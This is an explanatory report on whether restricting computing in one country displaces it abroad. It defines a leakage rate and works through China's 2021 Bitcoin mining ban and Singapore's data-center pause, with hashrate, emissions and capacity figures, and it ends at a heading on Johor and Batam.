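# Does restricting AI computing in one country move it to another?

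## What does it mean for restricted computing to move elsewhere?

Governments restrict activities that use a lot of computing for many reasons, including strained power grids, carbon emissions and the risks of advanced AI. Critics often object that unless every country adopts such a restriction, it only changes where the work happens. On this view, a ban on Bitcoin mining sends miners across the border, a freeze on new data centers sends builders to a neighboring country, and a limit on training AI models sends the training to wherever no limit applies. The world would have as much of the activity as before, and the country that acted would have lost the investment.

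The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists regulatory arbitrage, "where firms relocate to avoid stricter rules", among the problems that make AI hard to govern across borders. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the idea to computing power, usually called compute. They argue that a tax on data centers in one state or country gives mobile firms a reason to train and run their models in another, unless the jurisdictions coordinate. Konstantinos Komaitis, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), similarly predicted that British rules for online platforms would lead hosting providers to move their servers abroad to "more lenient regulation regimes".

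OpenAI has also warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The paper criticizes the wider belief that countries must give up safety rules to keep pace with rivals. A company's prediction about a rule that would cost it money is weak evidence of what it would do once the rule was in force.

How much computing a restriction would push abroad matters when a government is deciding whether to act alone or wait for an international agreement. International coordination would limit displacement, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it also constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can require long negotiations. A government that overestimates how much computing would leave may wait years for an agreement it did not need, while one that underestimates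 it may push the work to a country that supervises it less.

### Data centers, AI training and Bitcoin mining

A data center is a building that houses racks of servers, storage and networking equipment, along with the machinery to power and cool them. Servers use about 60 percent of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling uses from about 7 percent at efficient large sites to over 30 percent at less efficient corporate ones.

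Most AI training happens in such buildings. To train a model, a developer feeds it vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to capture the patterns in that data. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that recent training runs for frontier models, the most capable of their time, took around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. To finish in a reasonable time, companies use hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. The final training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, and the power needed for a frontier run has roughly doubled every year. At each of the three developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research computing, so a rule that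 covered only final runs would leave most of that computing unrestricted.

Bitcoin mining is a simpler use of electricity. Machines around the world, rather than a bank, keep Bitcoin's ledger. They compete to add the next batch of transactions by guessing numbers until one of the numbers, put through a fixed formula, produces a result below a target. The winner collects new bitcoin and transaction fees. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's expected share of the rewards depends on how many guesses its machines make per second, called its hashrate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), which surveyed 49 firms with nearly half of the network's hashrate, estimated that mining used 138 terawatt-hours a year as of mid-2024, or 0.54 percent of the world's electricity.

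Cheap electricity matters more to miners than to AI operators when they choose a location. Electricity makes up more than 80 percent of miners' cash operating costs in the Cambridge survey. For AI, as Ostrovsky notes, energy costs little compared with the hardware, and an operator that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

### Stopping, complying, hiding or moving

A miner or an AI developer can respond to a new restriction by stopping. That computing then disappears from the country and, unless someone else takes it up, from the world.

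Companies can also keep their computing where it is and comply, by paying the tax or changing how they work. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on electricity or water could push AI companies toward more efficient training. They also expect some firms to restructure, or to stay just below whatever cutoff the law sets. Lawyers use the word "avoision" for conduct in the gray area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* classifies the forms it could take under the European Union's AI Act. The paper also gives an American example. The recruiting-software company Workday has proposed rules that would cover AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision, so a tool that merely collates signals for a human recruiter might escape them. The computing stays where it is in such a case, but the rule restricts less of it than it appears to.

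Hiding means continuing the restricted computing in violation of the rule. Official figures then show a fall that did not happen, and anyone who relies on them will overestimate the restriction's effect.

When a firm responds to a restriction by moving its computing abroad, the result is displacement, which is activity that appears in one jurisdiction because another restricted it. The country that receives the activity is a permissive jurisdiction, whether it chose to allow the activity or has no rules on it. Firms can also combine moving with other responses, such as closing an old site at home, making another comply with the rules and opening the next one abroad.

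### What can cross the border

Sometimes operators move their existing machines. A Bitcoin miner's equipment is compact and needs little beyond power and an internet connection, which is why so much of it could move after China banned mining in 2021. AI servers are harder to move. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes racks the size of a refrigerator that can weigh more than a pick-up truck. In either case, the building, the cooling plant and the grid connection stay behind.

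New investment can move to another country without any equipment being shipped. A company that had planned to build its next data center in the restricting country builds it elsewhere, and the only sign in the restricting country is that the data center isn't built. Moratoria, which temporarily stop the construction of new facilities, mainly affect this kind of investment. For instance, the bill described in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office, would halt American construction until Congress passed laws to curb the centers' harms. Investment moves slowly. The IEA says a data center takes two to three years to bring into operation and the surrounding power infrastructure takes longer, although xAI once used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt site online in 122 days.

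A developer can also move only the computing job and leave its staff where they are. It rents servers abroad, sends its code and data over a network and collects the results. This may take very little time if the foreign data center has room. But chips and memory are in short supply, so the data center may be full. If it is, the incoming job displaces another customer's work, and total computing in the receiving country therefore rises by less than the size of the job.

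Finally, a company can move its legal headquarters or its staff and leave its machines where they are. Headquarters and machines are often in different countries already. The firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey had headquarters in 16 jurisdictions and operations in 23 countries. Moving also doesn't always free a company from the old rules. The EU's AI Act applies to providers outside the Union if they intend their systems' output to be used inside it. So when an AI company threatens to leave a country, it matters whether it plans to move its headquarters, its researchers or its next data center, or to stop serving customers there.

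### The leakage rate

Climate policy has faced the same objection for decades, and its researchers have a measure for it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. A glossary entry from a Brussels research center, CEESE's *Carbon leakage*, quotes a narrower version from the IEA, which looks at a single sector and counts only changes that result from the policy. The narrower version suits computing better:

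leakage rate = activity gained elsewhere because of the restriction ÷ activity lost at home because of it

If a ban removes 80 of a country's 100 units of some computing activity, and 60 units appear abroad as a result, the leakage rate is 60 divided by 80, or 75 percent. The ban still cuts the world total by 20 units.

If each unit abroad does 1.5 times as much harm as a unit at home, the 60 new units do as much harm as 90 units at home, and the ban removed only 80. The ban therefore backfires, leaving total harm larger than it would have been without it. In general, a restriction backfires when the leakage rate multiplied by the harm of a unit abroad relative to one at home exceeds 1. Activity abroad would have to be more than a third more harmful than activity at home if leakage is 75 percent, and more than four times as harmful if leakage is 25 percent.

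The harm from a displaced unit of computing depends on why the country restricted it. An Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data centers, and Faivre and Cen treat this burden as local. A data center built instead in a region with spare power and water would do less damage there, and Ohio residents would get the relief the policy was meant to provide. Carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, so the harm from emissions depends on how clean the two power grids are. If the worry is dangerous AI, the harm depends on how closely the receiving country watches its developers, which is harder to quantify than a grid's emissions.

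Leakage can occur even if no firm relocates. The IPCC describes two routes. Production can shift to regions with weaker rules, and lower demand for fossil fuels in countries with stricter rules can reduce the world price, leading other countries to burn more. Computing has close parallels to the price route. Bitcoin issues new coins on a set schedule however many machines compete for them, so when some miners shut down, the rest earn a larger share and have a reason to expand. AI chips that firms in a restricted country stop buying become available to customers elsewhere. Any resulting growth in computing elsewhere also counts as displacement, since the restriction caused it.

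How much of the world a rule covers also matters. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, finds that studies done before a policy takes effect estimate lower leakage when the policy covers more of the world's emissions.

### Why growth abroad is not enough

Both halves of the leakage rate are changes caused by the restriction, and most of the difficulty lies in establishing that cause. Each half should be compared with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the restriction, and not with the year before. The definition in IPBES's *leakage effect*, which the intergovernmental biodiversity panel took from a 2014 IPCC report, accordingly measures reductions "relative to a baseline".

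The baseline for computing is rising steeply. Data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and the IEA found that consumption at AI-focused centers grew by 50 percent. The IEA had earlier projected that data-center demand would grow between 2024 and 2030 by about 130 percent in the United States, 170 percent in China, 80 percent in Japan and 70 percent in Europe. Bitcoin mining's annualized consumption reached about 190 terawatt-hours in December 2025, 38 percent above the mid-2024 figure, according to preliminary Cambridge estimates reported by The Energy Mag in *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. A country that welcomed either industry in these years could expect to gain some of it whatever its neighbors did.

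The hypothetical ban shows how misleading a wrong baseline can be. In every row below, observed activity falls from 100 units to 20 at home and rises by 60 units abroad.

| What lies behind the figures | Lost at home because of the ban | Gained abroad because of the ban | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban caused both changes in full | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 45 of the 60 units abroad would have come anyway | 80 | 15 | 19% |
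| Without the ban, home activity would have grown to 140 | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| 20 of the 80 units missing at home are in hiding | 60 | 60 | 100% |

Timing helps to tell such cases apart. If a restriction caused the growth abroad, that growth should speed up after the restriction or its announcement, with a delay that fits whatever is moving. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) uses this kind of evidence for initial coin offerings, which are sales of new crypto tokens. It examines whether these sales shifted to Europe after July 2017, when the US securities regulator signaled in its DAO Report that they could fall under securities law. Europe had no region-wide regulatory shock of its own at the time, which makes American enforcement a more plausible cause of any sudden change, though the study notes that there may be others. Token sales were also unusually easy to relocate, whereas data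 centers take two or three years to build. Timing is weaker evidence for data centers because so much else changes during construction.

Tracking the same firms or machines across borders gives more direct evidence. For example, customs records may show shipments of used equipment, or a developer may cancel a project in one country and apply to build a similar one in a neighboring country. This evidence can still mislead, because the developer may have planned to build in both countries all along. Tracking individual firms also misses any growth among competitors that took advantage of cheaper chips or larger mining rewards.

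The remaining check is a comparison with places that the restriction did not affect. If countries too remote or too expensive to attract the displaced activity grew as fast as the supposed destination, the restriction probably explains little of the destination's growth. The control group has to exclude the destination, because including it would overstate the total loss. In the hypothetical example, the gap between the restricted country and the neighbor that received its 60 units widens by 140 units, although the world total falls by only 20.

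## Where did Bitcoin mining go after China banned it in 2021?

In April 2021 China hosted nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining. Its recorded share fell to zero in July, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Mining in the United States and Kazakhstan grew quickly over the same months. The episode became a common example of a computing ban that moved an activity without reducing it, and *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) describes it that way.

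Much of the mining moved abroad, but a large part of the industry either stayed in China or came back. The market shares that most accounts quote overstate how much moved in the first months.

### The orders of 2021

In March 2021, Inner Mongolia became the first Chinese province to ban mining on environmental grounds (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues 2022, *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*). In May the central government announced a national crackdown, ordered by its Financial Stability and Development Committee (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). Sichuan, Xinjiang and other provinces issued their own bans in May and June.

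Detailed national rules followed on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning agency, published a notice that prohibited new mining projects and told local governments to phase out existing ones. It also forbade operators to mine under the name of a data center (Global Times, 2021). Local officials had a reason to comply because Beijing would count the ban on new projects when it assessed their record on saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). CoinDesk's *Chinese Agency Reinstates Goal to Phase Out Crypto Mining Industry* (2021) reported that in October the NDRC put mining back on its list of industries to eliminate, almost two years after quietly taking it off. In November the agency said it would focus on industrial-scale mines and on state-owned bodies involved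 in mining, according to Caixin Global's *China Sketches Out Next Phase in Crypto Mining Crackdown* (2021).

Miners in China shut down in June, after the May announcement and the provincial orders, and world mining was already recovering by September. Anyone measuring displacement from the September notice would wrongly conclude that the ban had no effect on the world total.

Beijing had several reasons for the ban. *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the campaign began as an effort to control financial risk. The September notice cited mining's energy use, its carbon emissions and its small contribution to the economy. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (Estecahandy, 2023) adds that coal prices were rising sharply at the time and that the government was tightening its control of electronic payments. Miners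 moving abroad did not hinder the domestic aims, since a mine that left for Texas stopped using Chinese electricity. Only the climate aim depended on what miners did after they left.

### Why shares exaggerate the move

Most miners join pools, which combine the guesses of many machines and divide the rewards. A pool's operator can see the internet address each machine connects from, which usually reveals the country. The Cambridge researchers built their map of mining from addresses that four pools supplied. Those pools had about 37 percent of the network's hashrate when Rauchs described the method in July 2021.

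China's share on this map was already falling before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. Over the same period, the American share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 percent and Kazakhstan's from 1.4 to 8.2 percent. Some of the later growth in both countries would therefore probably have happened without the ban.

In June 2021, the Bitcoin network lost 38 percent of its hashrate. By the end of August, the United States had 35.4 percent of the remaining hashrate, Kazakhstan 18.1 percent and Russia about 11 percent, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). The American share had more than doubled in four months, which looks like a mass migration of miners from China to the United States.

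Most of that rise comes from removing China's share from the total. If China's 46 percent had vanished and no miner elsewhere had added or moved a machine, the remaining 54 percent would have become the new total, and the American share would have risen from 16.8 percent to about 31 percent (16.8 divided by 54). The middle column below shows the same calculation for the next two countries.

| | Share in April 2021 | Share if China's mining had vanished and nothing had moved | Recorded share in August 2021 |
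|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |

About three-quarters of the increase in the American share of Bitcoin mining would have occurred without any migration, because China's exit alone raised every other country's share. Russia's share rose by almost two-thirds, but it would have risen more if mining outside China had stayed constant. Russian mining grew that summer, but more slowly than mining in other countries.

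### How much moved, and how fast

Multiplying a country's share by the size of the network gives the amount of mining there. This is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a quintillion guesses. De Vries and colleagues put the network at 160 EH/s in May 2021, and the first row of the table applies the April shares to that total. The later rows are calculated from the national figures that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published in 2022. All figures in the table are rounded.

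| EH/s | Whole network | Recorded in China | Recorded elsewhere | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2021 | 160 | 74 | 86 | 27 | 13 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 | 121 | 43 | 22 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 30 | 106 | – | – |
| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 148 | 71 | 25 |

Some of the mining recorded outside China in August was probably in China all along, connected through foreign internet addresses. Recorded mining outside China grew by about 35 EH/s between the spring and August, enough to replace nearly half of what China had lost. But in September, 30 EH/s reappeared in China while the network as a whole grew by only 16, so recorded mining outside China must have fallen by about 15. So many machines abroad are unlikely to have been switched off or shipped back to China within a month. Ireland and Germany together accounted for about 11 EH/s in August, though Rauchs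 knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country.

The September figures are therefore a better measure of the first months. Mining outside China was then about 20 EH/s higher than in the spring, little more than a quarter of the Chinese loss. By January 2022 the increase had reached 62 EH/s. The network's total was almost back to its pre-ban level by 21 December, about six months after the shutdown.

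Not all of those 62 EH/s count as displacement, because miners outside China were already expanding. One North American company told The Information at the time that it would add 100,000 machines in the year from the first quarter of 2021 (*China's Bid to Squash Bitcoin Mining*). At the speed it quoted, those machines would supply 10 EH/s. Miners also had a strong reason to expand because the price of Bitcoin rose by more than 370 percent in the year to October 2021, by Mathis's figures.

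US hashrate grew from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 in June. By January 2022, it would have reached about 41 EH/s if it had kept adding the same amount each month, or about 53 if it had kept growing by the same percentage. It actually reached 71, roughly 18 to 30 EH/s above the earlier trend.

China's recorded mining was 34 EH/s lower in January 2022 than before the ban, so the excess growth in American mining alone equals between half and nine-tenths of the loss. Including any mining that moved to Kazakhstan would raise this leakage rate. The rate would be lower if the higher Bitcoin price caused part of the excess American growth, or if Chinese mining would have grown without the ban. A rate of half or more within seven months is plausible, but the data do not support a more exact estimate.

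Ibañez and colleagues argue that world mining should eventually return to its old level even if no machines move. The rewards that Chinese miners had earned went to miners elsewhere, who could expand until competition pushed profits back down. By their reasoning, if the ban did not change Bitcoin's price, hashrate would recover completely and the leakage rate would approach 100 percent.

That conclusion depends on other countries having enough machines and enough power as cheap as China's. If their power costs more, mining becomes unprofitable at a lower worldwide total, and some of the mining China lost is never replaced. The recovery by December fits the argument, but the large rise in Bitcoin's price could also have caused it.

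### Why miners could leave so quickly

Chinese miners were used to moving. Every year, many of them took their machines from Xinjiang, where most electricity came from coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was abundant and cheap. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 percent at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1 percent at its peak. Miners could take the same equipment abroad, shipping whole containers fitted with machines and cooling. Some sites needed no grid connection because they generated their own power from gas.

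Miners also had no nearby customers to keep them in China. The Bitcoin network pays a miner the same reward in Kazakhstan as in Sichuan. A slow internet connection reduces revenue a little, since a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing, but a miner otherwise loses nothing by being far from users. Mining doesn't need many workers either.

Many owners could move their machines without building anything at their destination, by signing a hosting contract with a company that rents out space and electricity. The sales manager of Enegix, which had just built Kazakhstan's most powerful mine (180 megawatts), told Estecahandy that the company received dozens of calls a day from China after the announcement. Other owners sold their machines and left the business. A dealer in Astana, the Kazakh capital, recalled buying "a huge amount" of used machines and quickly finding local buyers. These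 machines still crossed the border, so the effect on world mining was the same as if their original owners had kept running them abroad.

Sang and colleagues estimated in an earlier simulation, which Ibañez and colleagues use for their own estimate, that miners would need at most 55 days to relocate. The 2021 recovery was slower than that in its first months, perhaps because too few sites had spare power.

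### Kazakhstan's power shortages and limits on miners

Kazakhstan was close to China, had cheap coal power, and had had a Bitcoin mining industry since 2017. Most of the country's electricity came from the north, and the lines to the south could carry only part of what the southern regions needed. Many small mines opened in the south anyway, some without telling the authorities. One student told Estecahandy about going to a party in a three-bedroom apartment in Almaty where two of the bedrooms were full of running mining machines.

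Kazakhstan's electricity use rose by 8 percent in 2021, compared with the usual 1 or 2 percent. In the first ten months, it rose fastest in the south, by 11.6 percent. Repeated power cuts toward the end of 2021 forced miners to suspend work, and in early January 2022 the government shut down the internet for a week during deadly unrest. On 25 January, a blackout left southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan without power for around twelve hours. In Estecahandy's account, mining accelerated an existing problem. The power stations and lines were already old and failing, and they continued to break down after most of the miners had left.

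The government then asked most miners to stop. In March 2022 its financial monitoring agency announced that 106 mines had closed, 55 of them voluntarily and 51 because inspectors considered them illegal. Some belonged to relatives and associates of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, so the campaign also cut off income to a rival political network. A law that took effect in April 2023 requires licenses for both the site and the machines, and requires miners to send at least 55 percent of the coins they produce through services in the country's financial center, where the state can trace and tax them.

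Kazakhstan's share of world mining fell from 18.1 percent in August 2021 to 2.1 percent at the end of 2025, which again overstates the decline. Its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021 and was still about 22 EH/s four years later, while the world total had grown more than sixfold. Its hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s by the third quarter of 2026, when the country dropped out of the top ten, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Power use probably fell more steeply than hashrate, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity.

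National totals don't show where the departing machines went, but miners' accounts describe a second round of moves. An employee of a Western company that police had closed down told Estecahandy that the company would never return to Kazakhstan. *从中国矿场到全球棋盘* ("From Chinese mines to the global chessboard"), published by the Chinese industry outlet 算力之心 (2026), collected the experiences of Chinese miners five years after they went abroad. Those who rushed into Kazakhstan lost the power prices they had negotiated when new policies took effect. The founder of one investment firm recalled that in Ethiopia the electricity supply once fell suddenly to about 23 percent of normal, and many machines stood idle in buildings from which their owners could not remove them. Countries that took in displaced mining often imposed their own limits once it strained their grids. Russia formally allowed mining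 in November 2024, then announced the next month that it would ban it in ten regions until 2031. Ethiopia stopped issuing new power permits to miners in mid-2025.

### What the move did to emissions

De Vries and colleagues tested whether the ban had made Bitcoin mining dirtier. They matched the monthly Cambridge maps from September 2019 to August 2021 to the carbon emissions of each country's power plants, with a breakdown by state for the United States. They estimated that a kilowatt-hour used for mining caused 478 grams of carbon dioxide on average in 2020 and 558 grams in August 2021, an increase of 17 percent. The renewable share of mining's electricity fell from 41.6 to 25.1 percent. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and many of those who went to Kazakhstan relied on old, inefficient plants that burn hard coal.

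This result depends on which months are compared. In a normal August, Chinese miners would have been in Sichuan using hydropower, so a comparison with August 2020 would probably have found a larger increase than the comparison with all of 2020. A winter comparison would have found a smaller increase, because the same miners used coal power in Xinjiang during those months. China's share of mining had also fallen considerably between 2020 and April 2021, before the ban, so the ban cannot have caused the entire change.

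Hidden mining is a more serious problem, because the August map showed no mining in China. De Vries and colleagues suspected that the Irish and German shares were false. When they spread those shares over the other countries, the estimate rose to 574 grams. But if the miners behind the false addresses were still in China, the right correction depends on whether they used hydropower or coal, which cannot be determined from the addresses.

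*A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022), a later Cambridge study, found a smaller increase. It estimated the average at 491 grams in 2020 and 532 in 2021, a rise of 8 percent. In January 2022, the last month with data, it was 507 grams, 3 percent above 2020. These figures include other greenhouse gases, so the percentage changes are easier to compare with the earlier study than the gram amounts. Hydropower's share of the electricity fell by 15 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, and gas and nuclear power, which are more common in the United States, made up nearly all the difference. Coal's share fell slightly.

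If carbon per kilowatt-hour rose 17 percent, total emissions would still have fallen as long as miners cut their electricity use by at least 14 percent. If it rose 8 percent, a cut of about 8 percent would have been enough. In the early summer of 2021, mining fell by much more than either amount, so emissions probably fell for a few months. Once mining recovered, the dirtier electricity would have pushed emissions above their earlier level, contrary to the ban's climate aim. Emissions fell again in 2022, by about 14 percent, but Neumueller attributes this to lower mining revenue, which led miners to retire their least efficient machines.

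In simulations, the effect of a mining ban on emissions depends heavily on where the miners go. Before China's ban, Sang and colleagues estimated that it would reduce global mining emissions by 0.2 percent if the hashrate spread over other countries in proportion to their existing shares, but raise them by 4.4 percent if miners went wherever power and shipping costs made mining most profitable. Ibañez and colleagues prefer the proportional method, partly because miners replace their machines every few years and can choose a new location when they do. They applied it to the mining that remained in China after 2021 and estimated that removing all of it would cut emissions by 2.1 million tonnes a year, mostly because so much of it runs on coal in Xinjiang. A ban in Sichuan alone would add 1.7 million tonnes, while a ban in Kazakhstan would cut emissions by 3.4 million tonnes. Kazakhstan's own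 crackdown may therefore have offset some of the emissions added when miners left China.

### How much mining stayed in China or came back

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 22.3 percent of the world total in September and 21.1 percent in January 2022. Its researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in one month. They thought it more likely that a good number had kept mining secretly through foreign IP addresses, and by September felt confident enough to use Chinese ones.

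The size of the network can be used as an independent check, because disguising a machine's location does not change how many guesses it makes. Anyone can estimate the total number of guesses from how often miners complete a new batch of transactions. De Vries and colleagues calculated that by the beginning of July the total was 45 percent below its May level, close to the 44 percent share that the map had shown for China before the crackdown. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) makes a similar comparison and concludes that pools were unlikely to have helped many Chinese miners hide. The match suggests that nearly all Chinese machines actually stopped for a time. Many then restarted inside the country during July, August and September, first under foreign addresses and later under Chinese ones. That would also explain part of the network's early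 recovery, which Rauchs had interpreted as a sign that Chinese equipment was working overseas.

The Cambridge map has not been updated since January 2022. The main current source is Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, a company that runs a mining pool, trades machines and sells the software that controls them. Hashrate Index estimates each country's share from a weighted mix of pool data, machine sales and use of that software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Sales records are harder to falsify with a foreign internet address, but they show where a buyer took delivery, which may not be where the machine runs. The weights are also a matter of judgment.

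Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimates that China had 14.1 percent of world mining in October 2025, behind the United States and Russia. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 percent, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. China's share of revenue at Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, rose from 2.8 percent in 2022 to 30.3 percent in 2024, which also suggests a rebound. Canaan attributes its growing Chinese sales to a higher Bitcoin price, American tariffs and a subtle change in China's attitude to digital assets.

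Whether China's mining has recovered depends on the measure. In October 2025, its share of the network was less than a third of what it had been before the ban, but its hashrate, about 145 EH/s, was twice as high. Electricity use, which is closer to what Beijing wanted to save, fell by about half, from about 6 gigawatts in the spring of 2021 (46 percent of a 13-gigawatt network) to about 3 gigawatts in late 2025 (14 percent of a network that used roughly 190 terawatt-hours a year). The 2025 estimate assumes that Chinese machines were of average efficiency. China's share was already declining before 2021, which suggests that some of the drop in electricity use would have happened without the ban.

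Cheap power brought miners back. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that much of the region's energy "cannot be transmitted out", so people use it for mining. A source at a machine maker said that local governments short of cash had also invested too much in data centers, which left them with unused electricity and computing power. This gave the officials responsible for enforcing the ban some reason to overlook violations. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported in October that most people in the industry already accepted that mining had never entirely left China.

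### Enforcement in Xinjiang since December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, wrote on X that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China and that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day. Industry sources gave Harper the same figure in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025), and one said the central government had begun an extended inspection.

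Pool data suggest a much smaller lasting loss. American miners had cut their power use at the same time because of a cold snap, and the two pools that lost the most hashrate, about 200 EH/s together, mainly serve North America, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025). Most pools had recovered within days, except SpiderPool, a pool of Chinese origin, which remained about 20 EH/s down. Some miners may also have switched off during the inspections and quietly restarted afterward. TheEnergyMag concluded that the authorities had tolerated remote mines that kept a low profile, and that some operators had drawn attention to their mines by boasting about them on Chinese social media.

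Hashrate Index lowered its estimate for China from 145 to 125 EH/s in early 2026 and to 115 EH/s by the third quarter, though it relies partly on pool data. Philpot links the decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. But the whole network shrank by 12 percent between the first and third quarters because mining had become less profitable. Mining in China fell by only 8 percent over that period, so the country's share rose from 11.7 to 12.2 percent.

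Some of the machines that stopped in Xinjiang may have left the country. In the quarter of the shutdown, estimated hashrate rose from 0.3 to 4 EH/s in Pakistan and from 1.5 to 4 EH/s in Kyrgyzstan, which both border Xinjiang. The timing is consistent with machines moving there, and the combined gain would equal about a third of China's loss. But Philpot suggests that new mining rules could explain the rise in Kyrgyzstan, and that the rise in Pakistan could come from new sites or from older ones that earlier estimates had missed. By the third quarter of 2026, Pakistan's figure had fallen to 2.5 EH/s.

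## Where did data centers go when Singapore stopped approving them?

In 2019 Singapore told data-center companies that it would approve no new sites for the time being. China's later ban on Bitcoin mining forced working machines to stop, but Singapore's pause left existing centers running, so only new investment could move abroad. Much of that investment seems to have gone to Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore. Johor's running capacity grew from 10 MW in 2021 to 1,110 MW by mid-2026, about as much as Singapore's by one count. In *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*, Lim calls this growth "a direct consequence of spillover demand from Singapore".

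The pause probably explains why developers first went to Johor, but it explains less of what they have built there since. Most of the capacity opened years after the pause ended, and the biggest sites are several times larger than the average center Singapore used to approve.

### The pause and the quotas that followed

In its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), Singapore's trade ministry (MTI) told Parliament that the government had stopped releasing state land for data centers and halted their development on existing state land. The government had approved 14 centers with 768 MW of capacity in the previous five years, up from 12 centers with 307 MW in the five years before that. By 2021 the industry used about 7 percent of the electricity in Singapore, which has little land and imports its fuel. Companies could still finish centers that the government had already authorized,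 according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

The ministry announced in January 2022 that it had finished its review and would be "more selective" from then on. In July it invited companies to compete for new capacity. iTNews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reported a limit of 60 MW a year, in blocks of 10 to 30 MW. A new center also needed a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, meaning the whole building could draw at most 1.3 times as much electricity as its computing equipment. Companies submitted more than 20 proposals. A year later the government awarded about 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance.

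In May 2024 the government said it aimed to provide at least 300 MW more, but it allocated none of this until August 2026. It then gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, again choosing from more than 20 proposals (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*). The conditions had become stricter. Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* lists a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 and a requirement to get at least half the power from approved green sources.

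These awards take years to become working data centers. Equinix, which won its award in 2023, plans to open its center by the end of 2026. The 2026 winners must build on Jurong Island, an industrial island off the main one, where the market research firm DC Byte expects no data center before 2029 or 2030. The two rounds total 280 MW in the seven years after the pause began, so the restriction continued in a milder form after 2022.

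### Less room and higher prices in Singapore

Singapore's running capacity kept growing because companies were still completing older projects. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) gives about 1,000 MW for 2021, and the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), now puts it above 1,400 MW. Some of the increase may come from better counting. In June 2024 the research firm BMI raised its estimate from 876 to 1,400 MW, probably to include centers that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own and rarely disclose, according to The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments*. The property consultancy Knight Frank counts only 1,118 MW.

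Data center space in Singapore became scarce. Less than 2 percent of capacity was vacant in 2022, and iTNews Asia reported that prices had been rising since 2020. Vacancy was still only 4.9 percent in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

*Green FinTech and Data Centres in Singapore* (Chow, Lai and Liu, 2023) reports interviews with 31 people in and around the industry about which customers stayed and which left. Customers with sensitive data, or with services that need very fast responses, had little choice but to stay and pay more. Storage, video streaming and social media could move to places with cheaper land and power. The interviewees expected AI to stay in Singapore along with financial trading, but they underestimated how much AI computing Johor would attract.

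### Running and planned capacity in Johor and Batam

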